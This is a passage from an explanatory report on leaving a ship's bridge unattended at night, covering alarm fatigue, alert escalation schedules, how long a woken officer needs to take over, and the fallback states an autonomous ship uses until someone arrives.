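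Lloyd's Register's follow-up study, reported in *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), is more relevant to sleep because it included ships with unattended engine rooms. It covered 11 ships, more than 2,000 days and 40 million recorded events. On the ships with unattended engine rooms, at least one alarm interrupted about 63% of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. If alarms came at random, that would mean an average of one a night. Real alarms come in bursts, so the average is probably higher.

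Unattended engine rooms were meant to allow engineers to sleep, but alarms still disturb them on about 63% of nights. An unattended bridge could add to the problem. If navigation alarms disturbed half of all nights, independently of engine alarms, a person who had to answer both would sleep undisturbed on only about 18% of nights (0.37 × 0.5). One person might have to answer both on a ship with a very small crew, where the navigator is the engineer's backup.

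Crews cope with constant alarms in ways that make a real one easier to miss. During one cruise ship's departure, researchers watched a watchkeeper silence 34 of 42 alarms as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in that time, so the other 64 either sounded at the same time as others or made no sound because someone had silenced them earlier and never acknowledged them. Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* adds that some crews physically bypass alarm circuits. An on-call officer could similarly muffle a cabin alarm with a towel.

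Crews can miss the significance of an alarm, as happened on the cruise ship Viking Sky. According to Schliemann-Haug, its engine crew acknowledged 18 alarms about low lubricating oil in four hours on the morning of 23 March 2019, each of which cleared within seconds. Later that day, in heavy seas off Norway, the low oil caused the generators to shut down, and the ship lost all propulsion. About 1,000 alarms sounded in the first ten seconds. The engineers needed 39 minutes to find the cause, refill the oil and restore power. By then, the ship had drifted to within about its own length of the rocks.

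The first 18 alarms were correct, though each seemed harmless on its own. A system that called an officer only for alarms lasting longer than, say, a minute would have filtered out all 18. Such a system should also count repetitions and call somebody when a brief alarm keeps coming back.

False alarms are tiring, and they can also be dangerous when they trigger an automatic response. On the cargo ship Damgracht, a detector wrongly reported oil mist in the main engine, and the safety system shut the engine down. The ship then hit another, the AP Revelin, causing $3.4 million in damage. Designers of an unattended bridge have to choose carefully which alarms can stop or slow the ship before anyone has checked them.

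Fixing the most frequent alarms can quickly reduce the total. Lloyd's Register found that a ship's ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39% of the total on average, often because of poor adjustment or a badly installed sensor. On one large cruise ship, engineers who worked on the ten worst alarms cut the total by 21% in the first week. But even then, a ship may have far too many alarms for someone trying to sleep. The Maritime Executive's *LR Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Solved With Clear Safety Benefits* gives the target in industries ashore as no more than 30 alarms an hour, which fewer than half of the 11 ships met. That target is meant for an operator on duty in a control room, and even one alarm an hour would be intolerable for an officer in bed.

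### Priority and acknowledgement under the MASS Code

The Code sets principles for alerts but no times for escalating them. It builds on IMO's existing standard for bridge alerts, which sorts them by urgency. An alarm needs immediate attention and action, a warning needs attention before the situation becomes dangerous, and a caution is only for information. At night, a ship could wake the officer for every alarm, wake them for a warning only if it might become an alarm before morning, and show cautions only on the screen.

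An alert's priority should depend partly on whether anyone is on the bridge. If a spare radar fails while an officer is there, a warning may be enough, since the officer can keep a closer watch. If the bridge is empty, the next failure could leave the ship with no radar and nobody looking out, so the loss of the spare may have to wake somebody. The Code says alert management should take account of how the owner intends to operate the ship, which supports adjusting priorities this way.

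Under the Code, an alert should also give the person enough information to understand its consequences and decide what to do. A portable device that shows only "navigation alarm" does not do this. A message such as "ship ahead, 15 miles, be on the bridge by 02:12" would show a half-awake officer how much time is left and make it harder to go back to sleep assuming the system will manage.

The principle with the greatest practical effect is that officers should acknowledge an alert at the controls for the function that raised it, and sound should guide them there. An alarm about a dangerous vessel should appear, and "have to be acknowledged", at the control station for collision avoidance, which on most ships is the bridge. As with the engineers' alarm, an officer therefore can't properly acknowledge it from bed.

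This is a sensible safeguard, because people can press a button and fall asleep again. In Schliemann-Haug's timeline of an alarm response, acknowledging the alarm is also a separate step from diagnosing the problem, choosing an action and carrying it out. But if the system waits for the officer to reach the bridge, it can't detect for the first few minutes whether they are on their way or still asleep.

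Two separate signals would solve this. The officer answers in the cabin to show that they are awake, which quietens the alarm but leaves the timer running. The timer stops only when somebody acknowledges the alert on the bridge. The cabin button should be out of reach of the bed.

IMO specifies automatic escalation only for fire. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm should sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. The Code again gives no time limit, so the owner has to propose one and the flag state has to accept it.

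### A sample schedule

The following schedule is an illustration that no regulator or manufacturer has proposed. It assumes a ship with three deck officers besides the master, each of whom needs 6 minutes to reach the bridge and another 10 to get ready to take over.

| Minutes after the alert | If | The system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | in every case | sounds the alarm in the on-call officer's cabin and on the portable device, and shows the alert silently on the master's screen |
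| 1 | the officer hasn't answered | sounds the alarm in the master's cabin too |
| 3 | neither has answered | calls the other deck officers and the chief engineer |
| 5 | nobody has answered | sounds the alarm throughout the ship and begins to enter a fallback state |
| 7 | somebody has answered, but nobody has acknowledged the alert on the bridge | calls the master and the other deck officers, even if the first person has answered |

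The times between stages are similar to those of the bridge watch alarm. The first interval is short, so the alarm will sometimes wake the master unnecessarily when an officer is slow to answer. The last row covers an officer who answers and then goes back to sleep, falls on the stairs or decides that the call can wait.

To check whether the schedule is fast enough, the designer adds the time the system waits before calling the backup to the time the backup needs:

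waiting time + backup's takeover time < time budget

In the head-on encounter with radar detection at 20 miles, 27 of the 28 minutes remain once the computer has worked out the other ship's course. An on-call officer who responds normally is ready after 16 minutes. If that officer answers but doesn't arrive, the master gets the call at minute 7 and is ready at minute 23, with 4 minutes to spare. If the master needs the 20 minutes that Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest, there is no time to spare.

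If the radar detects the other ship only at 15 miles, the time budget shrinks to 20 minutes, or 19 after the computer has worked out the other ship's course. The on-call officer can still be ready in time, but the master, called as backup at minute 7, cannot. In this case the system should call both at once, so that either could be ready after 16 minutes.

A fixed schedule would therefore be a mistake. The system already has to estimate the time budget to decide when to call, so it can use the same estimate to decide how long to wait before calling the next person. It can let the master sleep while the officer gets up if there is plenty of time, but otherwise it should wake everyone who could help.

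## How long before the person called can take over safely?

Published estimates of how long a sleeping officer needs to take over run from under 10 minutes to an hour, and none is based on waking navigators and timing them. The officer has to wake up, get to the bridge, understand the situation and decide what to do. Some evidence exists on each step, though much of it comes from pilots, drivers and volunteers in sleep laboratories.

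Adding up the four parts would give the wrong answer. People think poorly for a while after waking, and they go on recovering while they dress, climb the stairs and look at the radar. The officer is ready only when both processes have finished:

takeover time = time to wake + the longer of (recovery from sleep) and (dressing + walking + understanding + deciding)

If an officer wakes in 1 minute, needs 20 minutes to recover and 12 for everything else, the takeover time is 21 minutes.

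### What 47 captains remember

The closest evidence from ships is a survey by Wróbel and colleagues, who reasoned that a master in a cabin is already in a similar position, because the ship runs without the master until somebody calls. In the online questionnaire, 47 masters estimated how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand enough to make decisions. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, with maxima of 10 and 30 minutes. Experienced masters gave times no shorter than those of new masters.

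The masters also described two particular calls:

| | Most recent emergency | Most stressful call |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the bridge and understand | 3.2 min | 3.1 min |
| Time budget | 10.3 min | 8.1 min |
| Officer's handover was effective | 32 cases | 27 cases |
| Officer's handover was partly effective | 5 cases | 9 cases |
| Officer's handover was ineffective | none | 1 case |
| Bridge alarms were ineffective | 9 cases | 11 cases |

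The people called responded equally fast in both emergencies, probably because the caller had no time to explain how urgent the matter was. After arriving, they had about seven minutes left in the recent emergency and five in the stressful one.

In the 37 most stressful calls, the masters rated the colleague's handover effective 27 times and the bridge alarms only 18 times. A colleague can say that the other ship has just turned, or that the radar has been behaving oddly for an hour. An officer called to an unattended bridge has only the alarms and displays.

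The three-minute figure relies on the masters' memories, and only 37 of them answered every question. Wróbel and colleagues don't report whether the masters were asleep when the call came. They also contradict themselves about the walk to the bridge, since they asked for the time to reach it but later write that the answers leave out the journey. In every case, an officer was handling the ship until the master was ready. Three minutes is therefore plausible for someone who is awake and has a colleague to explain the situation, but too short for an officer who has been asleep and finds the bridge empty.

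### Thinking just after waking

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and disorientation that follow waking, when people think and react less well than usual. *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance* (2013) describes an imaging study in which deep brain regions such as the brainstem were fully active almost immediately after waking, while activity in frontal areas used for complex thinking kept rising for up to 15 minutes.

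*Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account, reviewing 70 experiments for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In one of the two experiments that tested decisions like those a woken officer might face, Bruck and Pisani (1999) woke volunteers twice during the night and had them direct fire engines and helicopters against a simulated wildfire. For the first three minutes, the volunteers performed at about half their best level. After 20 minutes they reached about 80% of normal, and they were still below their best when the test ended at half an hour.

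In 2011, Horne and Moseley gave part-time junior officers a written exercise in which snipers attack their platoon and the situation suddenly changes halfway through. One group of ten did it shortly after 3 a.m., six minutes after waking from three hours' sleep. The other ten did it in the morning, more than an hour after waking from a full night's sleep. Eight of the woken officers failed, compared with three of the rested ones, and four of the woken officers could not cope with the sudden change at all. The woken group recognised threats and drew up plans as well as the rested group, but did worse at using their people and equipment, finding cover and picking out the relevant information. The experiment can't separate the effects of sleep inertia, short sleep and the hour of the night, but an on-call officer may well face all three.

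Most of the 16 experiments on waking at night found that sleep inertia ended within 2.5 to 30 minutes. One found slower reactions 47 minutes after a half-hour nap. Another found that the effect lasted 60 minutes in hospital doctors in training who had slept about two hours on call, though it tested each doctor only once. These durations may be somewhat too short, because researchers usually consider sleep inertia over when performance no longer differs significantly from normal, and a small experiment can easily miss a remaining difference.

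Some researchers avoid choosing an end point by fitting a curve to the recovery:

remaining impairment = initial impairment × e^(−t/τ)

Here t is the time since waking and τ, the time constant, is how long people take to lose about 63% of the impairment. For people waking in the morning after a full night, one study found a τ of 18 minutes in a short-term memory task, and another found 70 minutes in mental addition. The difference is large:

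| Minutes after waking | Impairment left if τ = 18 min | Impairment left if τ = 70 min |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 93% |
| 10 | 57% | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | 75% |
| 30 | 19% | 65% |
| 60 | 4% | 42% |

The shorter constant fits the other evidence better. Bruck and Pisani's volunteers recovered at roughly that rate, and other experiments with mental arithmetic found that the effect disappeared within about half an hour.

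How impaired a person is at first depends on the time they wake and how deeply they were sleeping. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (2023) puts the worst time at about 3 to 5 a.m. for someone who normally sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. Waking from deep sleep is also worse than waking from light sleep, which is why naps of 20 minutes or less cause little sleep inertia. An officer who sleeps for hours needs deep sleep and can't avoid it.

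Lack of sleep matters most for shipping. In a 2019 experiment by McHill and colleagues, people allowed 8 hours of sleep a day recovered within 10 to 20 minutes of waking. When they were allowed only 5.6 hours, they took more than 70 minutes. An unattended bridge will make officers quicker to take over if it lets them sleep properly, but if the owner uses it to sail with a smaller, more tired crew, the alarm will wake people who may need over an hour to recover.

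Jay and colleagues (2019) got a more encouraging result when they woke volunteers at 4 a.m. after five hours of sleep. Some woke to an alarm, put on a firefighter's jacket and shoes and walked quickly to the test room, much as an officer might hurry to the bridge. At the first test, seven minutes after waking, they reacted normally, though they still felt sleepy. Volunteers whom staff had woken gently also reacted normally, so the hurry made no difference. But the test measured how fast people responded to a signal, whereas Horne and Moseley's officers failed at judgement. A newly woken officer may therefore be able to carry out a drilled action, such as stopping the engine, well before they can work out which of three ships is the danger.

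People can also misjudge how alert they are. In nine of the 30 experiments that compared how people felt with how they performed, they performed worse without feeling any sleepier, so an officer who says they are wide awake may be wrong.

None of these experiments tested navigators, and nearly all took place in laboratories. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon (2024), in *Sleep inertia in aviation*, call it hypothetical to extend such results even to pilots. The exact number of minutes may therefore differ at sea, but the volunteers' brains were not unusual, so it would be surprising if seafarers woke up much faster.

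### Getting to a dark bridge

Mustering time is the easiest part to measure, since an owner can do it with a stopwatch and an unannounced alarm. IMO's guidelines for planning evacuations assume that passengers take 10 minutes at night, and 5 by day, to begin moving after the alarm. An on-call officer with clothes laid out and a drilled routine should be faster. On most cargo ships, the cabins are in the same block as the bridge, a few flights of stairs below it, so the walk takes only a minute or two. But sleep inertia also affects balance and coordination, and an officer who runs up steep stairs on a rolling ship may fall.

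At night the officer also has to wait for their eyes to adjust to the dark so that they can see out of the window. The eye's cones, which serve daylight vision, adjust in about 10 minutes. The more sensitive rods, which the officer needs to see an unlit boat or a dim light, take 30 minutes or longer. STCW already forbids an officer to take over the watch before their eyes have adjusted. This is one reason Lehtovaara and Tervo allow up to 45 minutes on the bridge.

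Much of that time is avoidable. Someone who has been asleep in a dark cabin wakes with their eyes already adapted to the dark, and loses that adaptation only by switching on a bright lamp or walking along a lit corridor. Rods respond very little to deep red light, so dim red lighting from the bunk to the bridge would preserve most of the officer's night vision.

Light is also one of the better remedies for sleep inertia. In a 2022 experiment, people who woke from deep sleep into blue-enriched light missed fewer signals than people who woke into very dim red light, but blue-enriched light would ruin an officer's night vision. A 2019 experiment by Figueiro and colleagues suggests that red light from goggles may be a compromise. After an hour's nap, people who put on the goggles recovered faster than people in dim light. The researchers tested responses to sounds, so someone would still have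 to check that the goggles preserve night vision.

### Control comes back before understanding

Research on automated cars shows that people woken from sleep can take the controls minutes before they can drive well, so the time they need to take the controls is not enough to judge when they are ready. Fischer and colleagues' review describes three driving-simulator studies by Wörle and colleagues (2020 and 2021), who let people fall asleep at the wheel of a self-driving car and then asked them to take over. The sleepers reacted about three seconds later than people who had stayed awake. All of them took control within the 60 seconds allowed, and in a second study they did so within 15 seconds. But they drove badly for the next three to five minutes, straying up to 25 centimetres within their lane. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% had strayed 5 centimetres in the same simulator.

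Even people who are awake need time to understand what they see. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people films of motorway traffic lasting up to 20 seconds and asked them to reconstruct the final scene. People placed the other cars about as accurately after films of 7 to 12 seconds as after longer ones, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds.

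At sea, where events unfold more slowly, it also takes longer to grasp how other ships are moving than where they are. A glance at the radar shows their positions, but to find out whether one of them is turning, the officer has to watch it for a few minutes or trust the computer's calculation. Under STCW, an officer who takes over a watch must also check the ship's position, course and speed, the state of the equipment, the weather and any dangers ahead. On an unattended bridge, the officer also needs to know what the system has already done, including any agreement it has made by radio with another ship.

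In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled industrial plants came to work 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing before they took over. These operators were awake and had a colleague to talk to, so a newly woken officer seems unlikely to be able to do the same reliably in three minutes.

### Pilots who wake up in the cockpit

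The most direct research on this problem comes from aviation. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly alone for up to two and a half hours during the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this could be as safe as having two pilots awake.

Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, studied sleep inertia in an Airbus A320 simulator. In three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer unexpectedly after about an hour because the destination airport had closed. Three minutes later, an engine caught fire. Two other crews completed the rest period as planned and faced the same fire 40 minutes after the rest period ended.

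| Average time from the start of the fire | Colleague just woken (3 crews) | Colleague long awake (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine set to idle | 0.5 min | 0.9 min |
| Fire button pushed | 1.0 min | 0.9 min |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 min | 1.0 min |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 min | 1.8 min |
| Warning cleared | 6.1 min | 2.3 min |

Both groups took about the same time to complete the urgent actions. The last step, which was not urgent, took longer, mainly because one crew needed 11 minutes. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, so the captain had to do both jobs.

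This was a mild test. The woken pilots whose sleep the researchers could measure had slept for only 38 minutes on average and woke from light sleep, at about 7:40 in the morning. The fire came four minutes later and called for a drilled procedure. Above all, every crew's captain was awake throughout, and one said he had deliberately slowed down to give his colleague time to wake up. If the pilot who judged himself unfit had been a ship's on-call officer, nobody would have been there to take over his part. After ten months of looking for volunteers, the researchers had only five crews, too few for statistical tests.

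*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes a second experiment, which used an Airbus A350 simulator to study how a lone pilot manages failures. One pilot, alone during a medical emergency in the cabin, first chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew noticed only after the resting pilot returned. Most of the pilots also found it hard to follow the rule that a woken colleague must wait out a fixed recovery period before taking part. They thought the rule was especially unrealistic when that colleague was the captain.

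Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They gave three main reasons: equipment can't yet detect an incapacitated pilot as well as a colleague can, nobody cross-checks a lone pilot's decisions, and it is unclear what a newly woken pilot can safely do. This is the researchers' conclusion and does not commit EASA. They could not assess equipment that the manufacturers had not described in detail, so their conclusion doesn't mean that they found the concept dangerous.

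Aviation doctors have similar doubts. Airlines already let pilots sleep on long flights, but those flights carry extra crew. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations* that data from those flights can't predict how sleep inertia would affect a crew of two. Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Report on pilot incapacitation management* that sleep inertia may itself count as incapacitation.

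A ship in mid-ocean can often slow down and wait, whereas a resting airline pilot has perhaps 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet. But the airline proposal keeps one qualified person awake at the controls, and the researchers still could not show that it was safe enough. An unattended bridge has nobody at the controls, so its designers have to show that the ship can operate safely on its own for longer.

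### Making the decision

An officer who is fully awake and understands the traffic can still make bad decisions. Bainbridge's paper explains why. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which leaves the hardest cases to people. Those people have had little recent practice because the machine does the ordinary work. They take over only when something is wrong, so they may need to do something unusual, which takes more skill than the routine job did. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

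How much skill officers would lose depends on how the ship is operated. Under ABB's conditions, officers would probably keep their skills, because they leave the bridge only for some hours on the open sea and navigate by hand near the coast, where most of the difficult traffic is. On the ocean-going bulk carrier that Øie and colleagues imagined, someone is on the bridge for two hours in every 290. If its two navigators share that time equally, each gets about one hour of practice in 12 days.

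Mental skills seem to fade faster than manual ones. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments. A navigator needs much the same mental skills to avoid a collision after an instrument fails.

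Another danger is mode confusion, in which a person misunderstands what the automation is doing or which tasks it is still handling. In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite-positioning antenna had come loose some 34 hours earlier, and the receiver had switched to estimating the position from heading and speed. The autopilot kept following this estimate. Several officers kept watch during that time without noticing the change, although the receiver's display showed it in small letters. A newly woken officer would have only minutes to notice such a change.

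Suppose the system has turned the ship 20 degrees to starboard to pass an oncoming vessel. The officer arrives, sees that the ship is off its planned course and steers back to port, into the other ship's path. To prevent this, the display should show the manoeuvre in progress and the reason for it, and the system should finish the manoeuvre before handing over if it can do so safely.

Trust also affects the decision. An officer who trusts the system too much may accept its picture of the traffic even when it called because a sensor was unreliable. With too little trust, the officer may take over before understanding the situation and undo a sensible manoeuvre. Needless calls can make an officer slow to come, and also too ready to agree with the system on arrival.

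### What might speed up the takeover

Caffeine has the best evidence of any remedy for sleep inertia. It helped in all five experiments that Fischer and colleagues reviewed. In one, soldiers woken at 1 a.m. chewed gum containing 100 milligrams of caffeine and reacted faster than a placebo group when tested 12 and 18 minutes after waking. An officer who started chewing in the cabin would benefit at about the time they were studying the radar. The soldiers also got back to sleep as quickly as the placebo group, which matters if an officer may be called again. Washing the face may help a little, but the evidence is limited.

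In one experiment, 75-decibel noise after waking eliminated the effect of sleep inertia on a memory task. IMO requires emergency alarms to be at least that loud at the pillow. Continuous noise on the bridge would drown out the radio, so designers could use it only in the cabin. Exercise may do more harm than good. After a 30-second sprint on an exercise bike, newly woken people felt less sleepy but performed no better, so a fast climb to the bridge may leave an officer feeling readier than they are.

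Better information should shorten the time needed to understand the situation. Zon and Roelen recommend that the resting pilot begin catching up alone while recovering from sleep, using a display that summarises how the flight has developed, before talking to the other pilot. They could not judge how well such displays work because the manufacturers had given them no details. The equivalent for a ship would be a screen showing why the system called, what it has done since, which equipment has failed, how the traffic has moved over the past half-hour, and how long the officer has to act. A high-speed radar replay would also quickly show which ships had turned.

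Part of the handover could begin in the cabin. A spoken summary lets the officer listen while dressing and doesn't dazzle them. Because the officer will hear it when sleep inertia is worst, the summary should be short and the bridge display should repeat it. A full radar display beside the bunk would give the officer a head start, but it is riskier because it might tempt them to stay in bed.

These displays can save only a limited amount of time. If the officer needs 20 minutes to recover from sleep and, during that time, 15 minutes for everything else, a display that saves 5 minutes of understanding doesn't make the takeover any earlier. It still helps, because the officer has longer to check their understanding of the situation before deciding. To shorten the takeover itself, the owner would have to reduce sleep inertia as well.

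Another approach, already used in aviation, is to delay the handover until the officer has recovered. EASA's guidance lets a pilot on an ordinary two-pilot flight nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes. The pilot should wait another 20 minutes and then get a briefing before taking control. The simulator crews had difficulty with a fixed wait even when a colleague was flying, and some suggested that talking might wake the sleeper faster than sitting in silence. On a ship, locking the officer out of the controls for a set time would be dangerous, since the system may have called because it can't handle the situation much longer. It would also conflict with the MASS Code's provision for an immediate override.

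A softer version would work better. The system would keep control by default for the first 20 minutes after the alarm whenever it safely could, but the officer could take over at any time with a deliberate action. Before an ordinary handover, the system could prompt the officer to point out the most dangerous ship on the display and say which way it is moving. This would be better than asking whether they feel awake, because it would test their understanding directly.

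Finally, crews can practise at night until the walk to the bridge and the first few actions are nearly automatic. Drilled skills seem to survive sleep inertia best. Simulator sessions could cover the rare failures that Bainbridge worried about. They should include some calls in which the system is right and some in which it is wrong, so that officers learn when to trust it. But officers lose sleep with every night drill, so owners can't hold these drills very often.

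### A range for a sleeping officer

The following estimate assumes that the officer normally sleeps enough, has a cabin near the bridge, walks there in dim red light and gets a clear handover display.

| Part | Quick case | Slow case | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waking and answering | 1 min | 2 min | assumed |
| Dressing and reaching the bridge | 4 min | 10 min | assumed, but easy to time on board |
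| Understanding and deciding | 5 min | 15 min | assumed, guided by the captains' recollections and Bainbridge's plant operators |
| Recovery from sleep, counted from waking | 15 min | 30 min | measured, mostly in laboratories and never on navigators |
| Takeover time | 16 min | 32 min | calculated |

In both cases recovery from sleep determines the total time, because it takes longer than dressing, walking, understanding and deciding combined. The least certain assumption is how much recovery is enough. Bruck and Pisani's volunteers were still slightly below their best after half an hour, so requiring full recovery would mean a longer estimate. An officer could probably carry out a simple, practised action sooner, 7 or 8 minutes after the alarm. Bright corridors would lengthen the slow case, because an officer who arrived after 12 minutes and then needed 30 for their eyes to adjust would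 not be ready to look out for unlit boats until minute 42.

The 20 minutes that Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest is within this range and is a reasonable typical time. But their rule requires the longest expected time, and 30 minutes is a safer estimate of that. Lehtovaara and Tervo's full hour is cautious for a rested officer but may not be enough for one who has been short of sleep for weeks, since McHill's sleep-deprived volunteers still had not recovered after 70 minutes. An owner who wants to leave the bridge empty should treat the officer's recent sleep as one of the conditions for doing so, like visibility or traffic.

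When two ships meet head-on at 18 knots each, the system would have to call the officer when they are about 13 miles apart in the quick case and 22 in the slow one. Radar can often detect a large ship at 13 miles, but the curve of the earth limits its range to about 22. In the slow case, the ship may therefore have to deal with the encounter before its officer is ready.

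## What keeps the ship safe until someone arrives, or if nobody does?

A sleeping officer needs roughly 16 to 32 minutes to take over, and some alarms go unanswered. Until someone takes over, the ship depends on the fallback states its designers prepared, and perhaps on a watchkeeper ashore. Stopping is often the right fallback on the open sea in fine weather, but any fallback can make matters worse in the wrong place, so the ship needs several and a rule for choosing among them.

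### Fallback states under the MASS Code

If one system leaves its operational design domain but the ship as a whole can still operate within its operational envelope, IMO considers the ship to be in a "degraded state", and it may continue operating. A ship needs a fallback state only if it has left its envelope, and it is in an "unsafe state" until it reaches one.

The owner has to define in advance the conditions for entering each fallback state and the steps for entering it, staying in it safely and recovering from it. This response must be testable. The ship should notify the crew and any remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains there, and raise an alert if it needs to enter one but can't. The response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the sea. If the fallback states can't handle the situation, the crew or operators turn to contingency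 plans, which might include calling a salvage tug or preparing to abandon ship.

Øie and colleagues propose that failures expected more than once a year should not force a ship into a fallback state. The ship should be designed to tolerate such failures, for example by having a second steering system.

### What the ship can do by itself

Øie and colleagues give ten examples of fallback states. Some are for ships in port, such as staying moored or interrupting loading. The table lists the main ones for a ship at sea, along with some measures from ordinary seamanship.

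| Fallback | When it helps | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Danger lies ahead and the ship can still steer | In a gale, or when another ship expects it to keep its speed |
| Stop and hold position | In open water with little wind | In a traffic lane |
| Limp to a safe place | The ship has lost some power and shelter is near | When the fault affects position-finding or look-out |
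| Drop anchor | In shallow water at very low speed | At higher speed, or over cables and pipelines |
| Controlled beaching | The ship is sinking or drifting onto rocks, and there is sand nearby | In almost any other situation |
| Call for help | Nearly always, if the call goes out early | When the ship relies on the call and does nothing else |

Slowing down helps most when the ship is the faster of the two vessels. If the 18-knot ship in the earlier example could stop instantly on detecting the 8-knot fishing boat at 3 miles, the two would meet after 22.5 minutes instead of 6.9. When two 18-knot ships meet head-on, stopping one of them at most doubles the time. Real ships gain less time because they take a long time to stop. IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a ship up to 15 times its length to stop from full speed with the engine in reverse, which is 1.6 nautical miles for a 200-metre ship.

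Slowing down can also confuse other crews. When two ships' courses cross, the collision regulations normally require one to give way and the other to keep its course and speed. If the ship that should hold its speed slows down, it may end up in the other ship's planned path.

A ship that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle. Under the collision regulations, it still counts as under way unless it is anchored or aground, so it may have to give way. A ship that can't manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance can show two red lights, one above the other, to tell others to keep clear. A ship in working order that stops because its officer is asleep probably doesn't qualify to show them.

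Holding position also requires working machinery. The two cargo ships that Øie and colleagues describe have a conventional propeller, a rudder and a bow thruster. They hold position by pointing into the wind or current and adjusting the power, which is much less precise than the dynamic positioning of offshore vessels. If the engine fails, they can't hold position. In a gale, a ship without power usually turns side-on to the waves, rolls heavily and drifts, and its cargo may shift.

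Anchoring needs much less machinery. Under the MASS Code, the ship should be able to drop its anchor autonomously or by remote control. But most merchant ships' anchoring gear is designed for depths of up to about 100 metres, and the chain can break if the ship is moving at more than a knot or two. B ZERO's depth limit allows an empty bridge only in water that is usually too deep for comfortable anchoring, so the anchor becomes useful only after the ship has drifted towards land.

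Beaching means deliberately running the ship aground on a soft bottom to avoid something worse. It is hard to reverse and requires judging the seabed, the weather and the damage, so an owner could reasonably leave that decision to a person.

### Why fallbacks need a ranking

Øie and colleagues want designers to rank the options, with a clear path from one to the next, because each can fail or be unavailable. A ship that can't hold position might try to anchor, for example. They call a state with no alternative left a "last resort", and the ship should normally be able to maintain it indefinitely. It might be able to do so at anchor in a sheltered bay, but not while drifting towards a coast.

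They also expect a ship in busy waters to have at least two fallback states available at all times. IMO asks for more than one independent state only if the risk assessment shows a need for it. Whether two states are independent depends on the failure. An engine failure, for example, rules out both holding position and moving slowly to shelter, but the ship can still use an anchor that drops under its own weight when the brake releases.

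The order in which the ship tries its fallback states also has to change along the route. In mid-ocean, a ship might first slow down, then stop, then drift and call for help. In a strait, it should leave the traffic lane before stopping. The owner can set an order for each leg of the voyage, and the MASS Code's standard record has a place for it.

The navigation system should not change the voyage plan without the master's approval, even to take an impaired ship to shelter. The master should therefore approve possible refuges, and the routes to them, before the bridge is left empty.

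### An unanswered alert as a trigger

Under the MASS Code, an officer's failure to answer an alert might not trigger a fallback state, because it doesn't obviously take the ship outside its operational envelope. Øie and colleagues add a missed response to the triggers, alongside serious equipment failures and external hazards, so the ship enters a fallback state if nobody answers within a set time. An owner could achieve the same by making a timely answer a condition of the envelope, which already covers how tasks are divided between people and machines.

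This makes sense because the system calls when it predicts that a person will be needed. If nobody answers, the assumption that made it safe to leave the bridge unattended has failed, even if the sea still looks empty. This approach also protects against a broken alarm, since the system can't distinguish an officer who is sleeping through the alarm from one who never received it. Meanwhile, the ship may be sailing towards the danger, with fewer ways left to avoid it.

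The ship's response should suit the alert. If a spare radar has failed, slowing down may be enough, and stopping in a traffic lane would be worse than continuing.

Øie and colleagues also recommend keeping the system that triggers the fallback separate from the main navigation system, because the navigation system may be what has failed. A frozen program can't detect that it has frozen, and it may also have stopped counting the minutes since the alert. A separate system could monitor a regular signal from the navigation system and act when the signal stops. It would need its own clock, power supply, and connections to the engine controls and alarms. It could be much simpler than the navigation system, because it only has to select from a short list of fallbacks.

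A separate supervisor can also be wrong. If it stops a healthy ship in front of another, it causes the kind of accident that the false oil-mist alarm caused on the Damgracht. A short warning would let somebody on the bridge cancel the supervisor's action, but it doesn't help when the bridge is empty. The supervisor should therefore normally begin with the mildest fallback that deals with the problem.

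### Steering failure 40 minutes from a shoal

In this example, the calls follow the sample schedule given earlier, and the other numbers are invented. A ship is travelling at 15 knots, with a shoal 10 miles ahead, when its steering fails. If it keeps going at that speed, it will run aground in 40 minutes. Instead, it slows steadily to 10 knots in the first five minutes and stops ten minutes later. It then drifts towards the shoal at 2 knots.

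| Time since failure | What the ship does | Whom it calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 min | The spare steering pump starts, but the rudder stays stuck amidships. The ship has left its envelope, so it begins to slow down and shows two red lights. | The on-call officer |
| 1 min | It continues to slow down. | The master too, because the officer hasn't answered |
| 3 min | It continues to slow down. | The other deck officers and the chief engineer |
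| 5 min | It is 9 miles from the shoal. Nobody has answered, so it puts the engine in reverse. | Everyone on board, and the coastguard and nearby ships by radio |
| 15 min | It has stopped 8.1 miles from the shoal and begins to drift. | Everyone, repeatedly |
| 40 min | It is still 7.3 miles away. | Everyone, repeatedly |
| 3 h 19 min | It is 2 miles away, where the water is shallow enough, and drops anchor. | Everyone, repeatedly |

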